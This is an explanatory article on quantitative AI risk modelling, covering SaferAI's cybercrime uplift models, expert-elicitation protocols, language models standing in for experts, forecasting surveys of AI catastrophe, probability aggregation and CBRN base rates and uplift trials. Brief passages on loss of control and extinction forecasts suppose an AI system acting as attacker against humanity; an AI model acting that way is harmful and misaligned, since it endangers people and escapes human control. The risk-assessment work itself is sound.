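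SaferAI describes its version of this calculation in terms of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The method averages each person's contribution over every order in which the people could have joined. When the factors are multiplied together and the modeller uses logarithms, the order makes no difference, and each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of its new value divided by its old one. A factor that falls gets a negative share, and SaferAI scales the shares so that they add up to 100% when the minus signs are ignored. In the example, a fall in damage per success from $200,000 to $160,000 would give shares of 27% for attackers, 58% for success rates and −15% for damage.

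Defences that cancelled the whole rise in success rates would cut the damage from $21.6 million to $9 million. That would remove 81% of the uplift, more than the original 68% might suggest. Keeping out the extra attackers, with success rates still at their higher level, would remove 46%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either measure would prevent the $4.2 million of damage that occurs only when there are both extra attackers and higher success rates. Someone choosing between safeguards should therefore run the model with and without each one rather than rely on the shares.

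### What the nine models showed

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives results for two levels of AI ability. The first represents the best systems of late 2025, and the second represents an imagined system that can do all the tasks in both tests. AI has improved a great deal since late 2025, so the first level no longer describes the systems available to criminals.

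At the late-2025 level, expected damage was above the baseline in seven scenarios. It rose most, proportionally, for phishing by amateurs. Otherwise there was no clear relationship between the attackers' skill and the help they got from AI, which counts against the common assumption that AI mainly helps beginners. At the higher level, expected damage rose again, and the ranges around nearly all the estimates widened. Experts had seen what existing AI could do for an attacker but had to guess about systems that didn't exist yet.

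The main cause of uplift varied by scenario, and a factor that accounted for most of the rise in one could be unimportant in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would raise the risk of getting caught and that criminals lack the infrastructure for them. Among the stages that determine the chance of success, AI tended to help most with execution, impact and initial access, though this also varied a lot.

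The team modelled ransomware and sabotage against both smaller and larger victims to see whether AI would encourage attackers to move to bigger targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware, where attacks increased considerably on small firms but only a little on large ones. For sabotage, the larger electricity company attracted relatively more attackers at the higher level of AI, but successful attacks on it still grew more slowly than on the smaller one.

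The strangest results are that, in the models, late-2025 AI reduced the expected damage from ransomware against large firms and from espionage. The team gives two explanations. First, the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them, and these small effects multiply. If four factors each fall by 10%, their product falls by 34%. Second, the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages.

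The second effect can be large. For quantities such as damage, the average of the team's distribution is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $200,000 and a range of $100,000 to $1.5 million, which gives an average of $400,000. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to $220,000 but narrows the range to between $150,000 and $290,000, the average is $220,000. The modeled damage therefore falls by 45%, even though the expert believes that AI makes the typical attack 10% more damaging.

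The second explanation is probably more important. Skilled attackers could stop using an AI tool that got in their way, so access to one seems unlikely to make them much less dangerous for long. The same narrowing affected individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it, so some of the seven rises may be too small. In the one scenario that both assessed, the human specialists also predicted much larger increases than the language model did.

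The team calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thinks they can still help with comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Comparisons between scenarios also need some caution, because narrowing the ranges can change the order of the scenarios as well as the size of the estimates, and it even turned some increases into decreases. A defender has more reason to trust a comparison within the ransomware scenario that human specialists assessed. In that scenario, privilege escalation was a greater obstacle than lateral movement for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with late-2025 AI.

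### Fifty small questions or one large one

This detail is worth adding only if it produces better answers than a simpler method would. In an exchange with the team in 2026, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger suggested that it might not. He guessed that you should estimate the yearly damage from a new AI system by describing the system to cybersecurity experts and asking them for the figure. He did not object to experts explaining their answers with explicit models, which makes the answers easier to check. But he doubted that anyone would learn much about the total by multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage.

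His main reason was that the multiplication leaves out things that could change the answer a lot. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attack. If companies lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Criminals may already have exploited the easiest targets. Defenders can also use AI to find the weaknesses in their own software first. Experts can take all of this into account, at least roughly, when they estimate the total directly, but not when they estimate the chance of getting through a single stage.

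The team answered that experts find narrow questions easier, as those in its workshops had said. It cited a textbook on expert judgement that draws on several studies from 1988 to 1996, in which splitting a question into parts produced better estimates than asking it whole. It admitted that those studies are old and may not apply here, and that multiplying the answers might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions. But a single total would not show where the risk comes from. Experts could say what they thought was driving it, but it would be harder to see exactly where they disagreed.

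The team had also found that experts agree more readily on narrow questions, which Roger thought was a bad reason to prefer them. Suppose two experts agree on every number in the worked example, so that the model gives $21.6 million with hardly any uncertainty. One of them privately expects the total to be $9 million because companies will improve their defences, and the other expects $50 million because the profits will attract more criminals. Since they agree on all the inputs, their disagreement must be about the model. Averaging their answers to the narrow questions would hide that disagreement and produce an estimate from a structure that the organisers chose and neither expert accepts.

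The team replied that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help tell this apart from a real disagreement. Narrow questions do help when experts interpret the question differently. They don't help with the two experts in the example, who understand the question but disagree about how people will respond.

Murray and colleagues had already described some drawbacks of dividing a question too finely. Experts who estimate a whole stage can allow for routes they haven't thought of in detail, but a list of routes will always miss some. And if experts imagine different methods when they answer different parts, the combined answer may not describe any possible attack. The team therefore stops dividing when a list of routes would add more error than it removes, for example where there are statistics on how often attackers get through a stage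 but not on how they do it. It usually keeps to the broad stages for attacks by states, whose methods are often unknown.

Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same AI systems. The team would like to use both, with the direct estimates as a check on the detailed model, but has not done so because putting one scenario to human experts took eight weeks and about $10,000. Asking the same experts for a total at the end, however, would add very little time or expense. If their totals averaged $10 million when their other answers multiplied to $21.6 million, the team could ask why they differed, and would probably learn which part of the model to fix first.

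### How people respond

Roger objects to three simplifying assumptions, all of which the team acknowledges: that the main factors are independent, that attackers use only the routes in the model, and that defences do not change.

The model connects the success rates at different stages, which all depend on the AI system's abilities and so rise together as its test scores improve. But Murray and colleagues point out that the number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success, although more people would presumably attack if attacks worked better. In the example, the success rate rises from 3% to 7.2%, so an attempt brings in 2.4 times as much money on average. If the number of groups grew in the same proportion, there would be 240 instead of 150, and the damage would be $34.6 million instead of $21.6 million. The team could add such links, but experts would then have to estimate how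 strong each one is, and a bad estimate might be worse than leaving the link out.

Risk models often include a "leak", a small probability that something happens by a route the modeller didn't think of. SaferAI set this to zero for simplicity. Suppose that the probabilities in the example cover only the known routes, and that if those fail at any stage, an unknown route has a 10% chance of working. The four baseline probabilities become 0.55, 0.46, 0.55 and 0.37, and the damage rises from $6 million to $10.3 million. With AI, it rises from $21.6 million to $31.1 million. Leaving out the unknown routes therefore understates the damage in both cases, but overstates how much AI multiplies it, giving 3.6 times instead of 3.0. This assumes that AI doesn't help attackers find unknown routes, which it may well do.

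The assumption about defences probably matters most. The team made it because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is a good reason to expect a delayed response but not to expect no response. Suppose the companies in the example respond by improving their security at two of the four stages. With AI, the probability of success falls from 0.5 to 0.35 at the second stage and from 0.4 to 0.25 at the fourth, and stays at 0.6 at the other two. The overall chance of success is then 3.15%, and 150 groups do $9.45 million of damage. The uplift shrinks from $15.6 million to less than $3.5 million, before counting what the companies spent on security.

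If attackers also respond, the extra profit that attracted them has almost disappeared. The success rate is only 1.05 times the baseline, so if the number of groups again follows the returns, there will be 105 groups and $6.6 million of damage. The total with AI can therefore range from $6.6 million to $34.6 million, depending on who responds and how, even though the experts' estimates of AI's effect at each stage have not changed.

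The damage also depends on how quickly companies improve their security. With the number of groups kept at 150, the damage over three years is $40.5 million if they improve it after one year and $52.7 million if they take two. The original model is best read as an estimate of what would happen if nobody reacted, not as a forecast. That estimate is useful to someone deciding how much to spend on defence.

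Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, a Bayesian network that includes both defences and attackers' abilities as variables. A user can strengthen a defence and see how the probability of serious damage changes. However, the arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network can't form a loop, so it can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. A modeller can solve this by including a separate copy of the variables for each month or year, but every copy needs more probabilities. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the model simple and update it often, but then somebody has to keep paying for the work.

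### Biological risk and loss of control

SaferAI has begun to apply its method to biological and other weapons of mass destruction. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses what would have to change for biology. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage and running the simulation would work as before, but the inputs would be harder to estimate. Experts on biological attacks have to reason mostly about events that have never happened, without the decades of incident data available for cybercrime. The panel would also need a wider range of people, including specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, because interpreting a test score in a laboratory setting and judging whether an attack is realistic take different expertise.

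The lack of past attacks also makes uplift harder to calculate. The cybercrime models express uplift as a multiple of the baseline, but if nobody of a certain type has ever attempted an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and so is any multiple of it. Experts then have to estimate how many attackers there would be with AI, without a usable baseline. This is much harder than estimating whether 100 groups would become 150. The SaferAI team had the same problem with cyberattacks that don't yet happen, such as amateurs attacking nuclear facilities.

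One alternative is to use fewer steps. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) starts from hypothetical results of tests on people. For example, it estimates how much the chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science undergraduates to carry out a dangerous laboratory task. It gives the author's low, middle and high estimates next to those of the reviewers, so readers can see how much the estimates depend on who makes them.

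The method fits loss of control less well. Murray and colleagues expected in 2025 that the method would carry over, but by the time of the exchange with Roger the team had chosen a very different and more qualitative approach. In the cybercrime models, AI makes existing criminals more effective, so modellers can compare the harm with and without AI. That comparison is meaningless when the AI system is itself the attacker. Jackson and colleagues also know of no list of stages for loss of control equivalent to MITRE ATT&CK, so a modeller would first have to decide what the stages are, and Carlsmith and his critics got stuck on that step.

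## Inputs from expert judgement

Most of the numbers in the cybercrime model are expert opinions, because nobody has measured how scores on a hacking test translate into real attacks. Researchers could compare attackers who have AI with attackers who don't, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* points out that such trials are expensive and that nobody could run a realistic one with a state's top cyber unit. Trials also can't measure AI systems that don't exist yet. Records of real attacks are incomplete because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

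A modeller who doesn't use an expert panel has to supply the judgements alone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the extra cyber harm from AI using illustrative attack volumes and success rates chosen by its authors. They say that a mature version would instead use estimates from a structured panel, along with incident data and better tests. Nuclear engineers have relied on panels for decades. For a 1990 study of five American power plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

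### The IDEA protocol

Groups of experts can go wrong when a senior or talkative member sways the rest, or when two people unknowingly answer different questions. The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to reduce such problems. Experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant in which the experts also talk to each other.

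In the first step, each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, giving written reasons. Murray and colleagues supplied past rates, incident reports and similar cases. They also gave the experts forecasting advice and practice exercises, because computer security experts may have little experience of estimating probabilities.

For each quantity, the experts give a best guess and a range, then say how confident they are that the range contains the true value. This reduces overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% range directly, because people tend to make such ranges too narrow. The stated confidence also distinguishes answers that would otherwise look identical. Suppose two experts both say that between 100 and 200 gangs will carry out an attack, with a best guess of 150, but one is 90% confident and the other only 60%. If their beliefs follow a bell curve, the second expert's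 90% range is about 52 to 248.

The experts then discuss their answers. SaferAI held this discussion online and had superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, question the experts about their reasoning. An expert might learn of a case that a colleague has worked on, or discover that half the group misread the question. Everyone then answers again in private, so nobody has to change their answer in front of the others.

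Only the second set of answers is used. The last step is to pool them, which SaferAI did by weighting every expert equally in the simulation.

### Nine specialists and one kind of ransomware

For the one scenario that people assessed, ransomware against small firms, the team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had a strong record or had taken part in similar studies. Nine accepted, and each made about 50 estimates twice. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, puts the cost at $10,000 per scenario, so all nine scenarios would have cost $90,000, which a government or an AI company could easily afford. The shortage of people is probably the more serious limit, because few specialists know both AI and cybersecurity well, and most of those the team approached did not take part.

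The team had no true answers to check the estimates against, so they looked for signs of good judgement in the estimates themselves. If people with the same evidence disagree, an expert who is far from the others has a reason to be less sure and should give a wider range. For each expert, the team calculated the rank correlation, across answers, between the width of the expert's range and the distance of their best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 means that the expert's ranges always widened as their best guesses moved away from the average, and 0 means that the two were unrelated. The nine experts' correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

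A low score doesn't prove that an expert was wrong. Someone who knows something the others don't may be right to stay confident, and the whole group may be mistaken. A high score can also be misleading. Questions about dollars produce wider ranges and larger disagreements than questions about probabilities because the numbers are bigger. Unless the analyst first puts the answers on a common scale, this raises the correlation, which makes a score of 0.08 look even worse.

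Two experts gave odd answers. One estimated a factor at only a third of its baseline value, as if AI would make attackers much less effective, and seems to have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. The identical estimates may have been deliberate, although they look careless. Some experts told the team that a test task had little to do with the stage of the attack they were estimating, and anyone who thinks so has no reason to change the estimate when an AI system does better on the test.

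The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks became harder. Their probability estimates differed less partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a stage already succeeds 60% of the time, its success rate can rise by at most two-thirds, but one expert can expect twice as many attackers and another 20 times as many. Total damage depends on both kinds of estimate, so most of the disagreement about it probably comes from the few factors with no upper limit.

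### Language models in place of experts

The team also gave the ransomware scenario to the five specialists it had simulated with a language model, and compared their answers with those of the nine people. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in damage was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

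The gap became so large because the total is calculated by multiplying several estimates, including the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success. If the model's estimate of each of these three is half the human one, its total is an eighth as large, even if the two agree on every probability. If each is 70% lower, its total is about one thirty-seventh of the human total.

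Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The language model's answers expressed doubt that an AI system able to solve every puzzle in a hacking competition would be much use in real attacks, which is reasonable. Other differences look more like faults. The model's five characters agreed with each other more than the people did, and it sometimes predicted that an AI system able to do a harder task would help less, even though the instructions said the system could also do all the easier ones.

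*Scalable Delphi* repeated the comparison with two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Their estimates were also close to the human panel's for probabilities and further away for quantities, but this time the quantities were not always lower than the panel's. At the higher levels of ability, Claude's estimates of how many attackers and attempts AI would add were higher than the human experts', while GPT-5.1's were closer to them.

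Both models also gave ransom payments below the baseline, and the researchers found out why by reading the models' reasoning. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by a victim who pays, but four of the five characters in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims (30% of $550,000). When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, and Claude's were at most 1.7 times that median. The same misreading would explain the human answer that was a third of the baseline, if that answer was about ransoms. In a human panel, someone has to notice a misunderstanding like this during the discussion, and correcting it afterwards means calling everyone back.

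The researchers also tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked for an estimate based on the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, the two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other scores. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the AI systems, so it came largely from information the models already had about how capable each system was. The models' uncertainty estimates were less reliable. The true score fell inside their plausible range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

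This is good evidence that language models can predict test scores, but weaker evidence that they can predict crime, which also depends on criminals' choices and on how the police and victims respond. In another test, the two models repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Their median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

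Agreement with a human panel is also an uncertain standard, because human panels disagree. In an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, two panels of cybersecurity specialists estimated the chance that criminals using AI systems of various abilities would succeed in one stage of an attack. The panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of the higher panel, closer than the two human panels were to each other, but no model could match both panels.

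Having one model play several characters does little to make its answers more independent. In the ransomware comparison, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points per question before they saw each other's views and by 0.5 points afterwards. The same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five characters played by one model are much closer to one expert than to five. A modeller who wants a second opinion should use another model and look at the spread of answers before the discussion rather than after it.

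### Forecasters and specialists

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on who gives them. The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in different risks, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results on AI with the institute, reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

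The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest, but its attempt to reward good answers is still instructive. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who predicted best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI specialists, the median chance of extinction was 0.24%, although that group had only five people.

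It is tempting to conclude that the better forecasters were less worried. But superforecasters beat the specialists only at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may show only that they know each other's views. (Whether anyone's skill at forecasting such rare events can be measured at all is a separate problem.)

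Part of the disagreement was about when very advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour at low cost would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after such AI arrived. Some participants thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that there were many ways to do it and that an AI system would need to succeed only once.

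In a later project, people from opposing sides spent months trying to work out why they disagreed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that their views hardly converged. They differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less in their moral values. The paper reaches a similar diagnosis from podcast interviews. This suggests that discussion in a procedure like IDEA can clear up a misread question in an afternoon, but may do little to reduce disagreement between people who understand the question and have different theories about the world.

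Narrower questions help because they make clear what the forecasters are assuming. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 general forecasters, to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that risk would change if AI systems reached certain levels of ability (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median specialist's baseline as 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on several assumptions about AI, one of which was that it could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Counting only 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. A reader can check whether AI has passed the test and, if it hasn't,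 knows that the second figure doesn't apply yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results for May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Combining these into an overall figure requires the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports an average of 23% among the experts in the panel's first results. If progress is otherwise slow, the overall risk is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or nearly 4%. It would be higher if some of the remaining 77% were assigned to a scenario in between.

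The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about larger disasters, but not about smaller ones. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

### Averaging answers that are far apart

The method used to combine experts' probabilities can greatly change the result. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 50%. Their average is about 25%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The two experts' odds are about 0.001 and 1. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.032, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

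| The two answers | Average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.0001% and 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% and 99% | 50% | 24% |

The average of two experts' probabilities barely changes if the lower one is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of their odds falls sharply, reflecting how much more certain an expert must be to say one in a million. The choice of method matters even more when the answers are more extreme. The lowest and highest estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers, one in five million and 77%, combine to 39% using the average and 0.08% using the geometric mean of odds.

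People who defend the average are usually thinking of experts with rival theories, one of which may be right. For example, the first expert may think that AI systems will never pursue goals of their own, and the second that they will. If a reader considers the two theories equally likely, the reader's probability of catastrophe should be 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 25%. The average also suits calculations of expected harm. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the experts expect losses of $1 million and $500 million, which average about $250 million. SaferAI's simulation in effect averages the experts' estimates, because it picks an expert at random for each run.

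The case for the geometric mean is strongest when the experts share a theory and have similar information, but each misjudges the size of a small number. Suppose the true odds are 1 to 100. One expert's odds are ten times too low and the other's are ten times too high, so they answer 0.1% and 9.1%. The geometric mean of their odds is exactly 1 to 100, or about 1%, while the average of the two probabilities is 4.6%.

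Supporters of the geometric mean also like how it handles new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Their original answers become 1% and 91%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 24%, the same as updating the pooled 3% directly. With the average, the order matters. Updating each expert first and then averaging gives 46%, but updating the pooled 25% gives 77%. A defender of averaging would reply that the evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. The second expert thought such evidence much more likely than the first did, and so deserves more weight after it appears. With the weights updated this way, the average is also 77%.

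Each method of combining experts' estimates has a weakness. One expert who answers 50% raises the average of a panel of ten to at least 5%, and one who answers zero makes the geometric mean zero. The tournament's organisers reported medians, which neither answer would move much, but a median can be unaffected by the views of nearly half the panel. Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, which works only if skill at those questions carries over to the ones that matter.

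### What "18 of 24" means

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. The study divided the risks from AI into 24 kinds, such as fraud, loss of privacy and weapons. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Assuming practical and affordable safeguards, they still gave five risks a chance above 10%, and all 24 a chance of at least 5%.

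In this study, an outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The first two thresholds differ greatly in severity, since treating them as equal values a life at $100,000. Hurricane Katrina did well over $100 billion of damage, so a financial catastrophe by this definition can be smaller than a single hurricane. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires ten times the study's $100 billion threshold.

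The researchers originally set the financial limit at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial of the survey showed that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage every year. Even the higher limit is fairly low for crime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence. If losses are added up over the five years, AI would need to cause only 4% of that to reach the limit. Raising the limit also left a gap in the scale, because the level below catastrophic still ended at $10 billion. An expert who expected $50 billion of losses had to choose between two levels that both excluded that figure.

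The 10% is a mean, so most of the experts may have given a lower figure. If three-quarters of them gave a risk 1% and the rest gave it 40%, the mean would be almost 11%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the worst outcomes. The form of the question may also have raised the figures. People who are unsure often drift towards an even split, and spreading 100 points evenly over five levels puts 20 of them on catastrophe. That may be one reason why no risk fell below 5%, even with safeguards.

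The researchers recruited participants by sending invitations, asking participants to suggest colleagues, contacting professional networks and letting people nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on the governance and risks of AI. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, almost the same share as in SaferAI's panel. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk varied from 34 to 163.

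All of this favours people who worry about AI, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. People seldom spend years studying a danger they consider imaginary, and those who think it urgent have more reason to fill in a long survey three times. Suppose half of all specialists put a risk at 20% and half at 2%, for a true average of 11%. If the worried half are three times as likely to respond, the survey average will be 15.5%. But specialists also know things that outsiders don't, and a panel without them would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. Saeri and colleagues chose them for that reason, and accepted that their probabilities might be less accurate than those of practised forecasters.

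It would also be a mistake to add the risks together, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But if the same few scenarios account for all the estimates, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The researchers didn't ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer it.

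The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides a rough check, because one of its questions used the same $100 billion damage threshold. The experts gave the event a 62% chance of happening, and a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it did happen. Together these imply a chance of about 15% by 2031, which covers every way AI might cause such an event and uses a threshold of 50 deaths instead of a million. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone. Some of the gap arises because the institute asked about a single event, reported medians, and left out harm to democracy or privacy. The institute also asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030, which is closer to what most people would call a catastrophe. Its median expert gave that a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

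## Inputs from measurement

Experts have less to guess when somebody has measured part of the answer. Five kinds of evidence can help, and they suit different inputs.

| Evidence | Input it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical base rates | Attempts, success rates and harm without AI | Few cases, many of them unreported |
| Controlled trials | How far AI changes one step for one kind of person | Small groups, and results that age quickly |
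| Benchmarks | How able an AI system is, from which experts estimate other inputs | Tests differ from attacks, and AI systems outgrow them |
| Incident reports | Which attacks happen and what they cost | Counts rise with reporting as well as with harm |
| Trends in capability | When AI will reach a given level | Very different curves fit the same data |

### Past losses and past plots

A base rate is how often something has happened before. It is the natural source for a baseline, but the available figures can differ widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two figures for the yearly cost of cybercrime. The higher is the estimate of about $500 billion mentioned earlier, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion and draws on surveys of British and American victims and on world spending on security. The lower is the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI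 in 2024, in about 860,000 complaints. If AI raises losses by half, the uplift is $250 billion on the higher baseline and $8.3 billion on the lower, so the total would be uncertain by a factor of thirty even if AI's proportional effect were known exactly.

Attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are much rarer, so the base rates come from small numbers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether plans that people wrote with AI's help were reliable enough to cause concern. For comparison, it counts how often real plots by non-state groups led to the use of a weapon, and how often thieves kept the nuclear material they took.

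| Past cases | Total | Weapon used, or material not recovered | At least 100 casualties | Threshold for 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plots | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) | 3% |
| Biological plots | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 | 4% |
| Radiological plots | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 | 2% |
| Thefts of nuclear material | 23 | 4 (17%) | – | – |

No biological or radiological plot had caused 100 casualties, and a threshold of zero would be useless, so the researchers used smaller disasters. Four of the 89 biological plots had caused at least ten casualties, which gave a threshold of 4%, and one of the 42 radiological plots had caused 50, which gave 2%. They call both figures reasonable upper bounds. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 3.4% for the biological plots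 and 7% for the radiological ones, so the biological threshold is a fair upper bound but the radiological one is too low.

The 17% success rate for nuclear thefts covers only known thefts. A theft that nobody noticed would also count as a success, and five of these would raise the rate to 9 in 28, or 32%.

The past cases may also differ in kind from the attacks being modelled. Specialists gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering a weapon, far below the historical 55%, and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, well above the historical 3%. So they expected nearly every successful delivery to hurt at least 100 people, whereas only 5% of the real uses did. The most likely explanation is that everyone in the study had to plan for at least 100 casualties, while many real plotters had smaller aims. A modeller who used the 55% as the success rate for mass-casualty attacks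 would be including attacks that were never meant to hurt that many people.

### Trials with and without AI

In a controlled trial, often called an uplift study, some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. The difference between the groups' results is a direct estimate of how AI changes one step of a risk model, so experts don't need to interpret a test score.

Gupta and colleagues ran such a trial with 527 participants, most of whom had a little training in a relevant science. One group wrote plans using only a search engine, another used an AI system from the start, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written with AI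 from the start and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard. After changes to its training and filters, the AI system no longer crossed the thresholds.

Nobody carried out these plans, so the scores are still expert opinions about what would have happened. Other trials suggest that the difference between planning and doing is large. Gupta and colleagues summarise two from 2026. In one, 57 novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tasks at a computer. In the other, among 153 novices in a real laboratory, AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, though it helped modestly with intermediate steps. The tasks and AI systems differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a good reason not to use a fourfold improvement on computer tasks as the uplift for laboratory work.

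"No significant difference" is also easy to misread as "no difference". If 4 of 75 people succeed without AI and 6 of 75 succeed with it, the best estimate is that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.5, but the 95% range runs from about 0.4 to 5. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 10%. The think tank RAND used 15 teams in its 2024 trial of biological attack planning, and one of Anthropic's laboratory trials had eight participants. A modeller should enter the whole range from a small trial rather than assume that AI has no effect.

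Trial results also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues point out that a trial's results apply only to the AI system it tested, which its makers may have replaced by the time the results are published.

### Choosing a benchmark

Benchmarks avoid that difficulty because anyone can run the same test on each new system at little cost. Murray and colleagues therefore preferred them to red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, although red-teaming gives a fuller picture.

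For its cybercrime models, SaferAI wanted tests that the best AI systems were still far from completing, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled steps in an attack. To keep the work simple, the team also required substantial, realistic tasks that it could rank by difficulty. It ruled out tests marked by an AI system, because old and new scores couldn't be compared if the marker changed. Most candidates failed because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on AI markers, which left Cybench and BountyBench.

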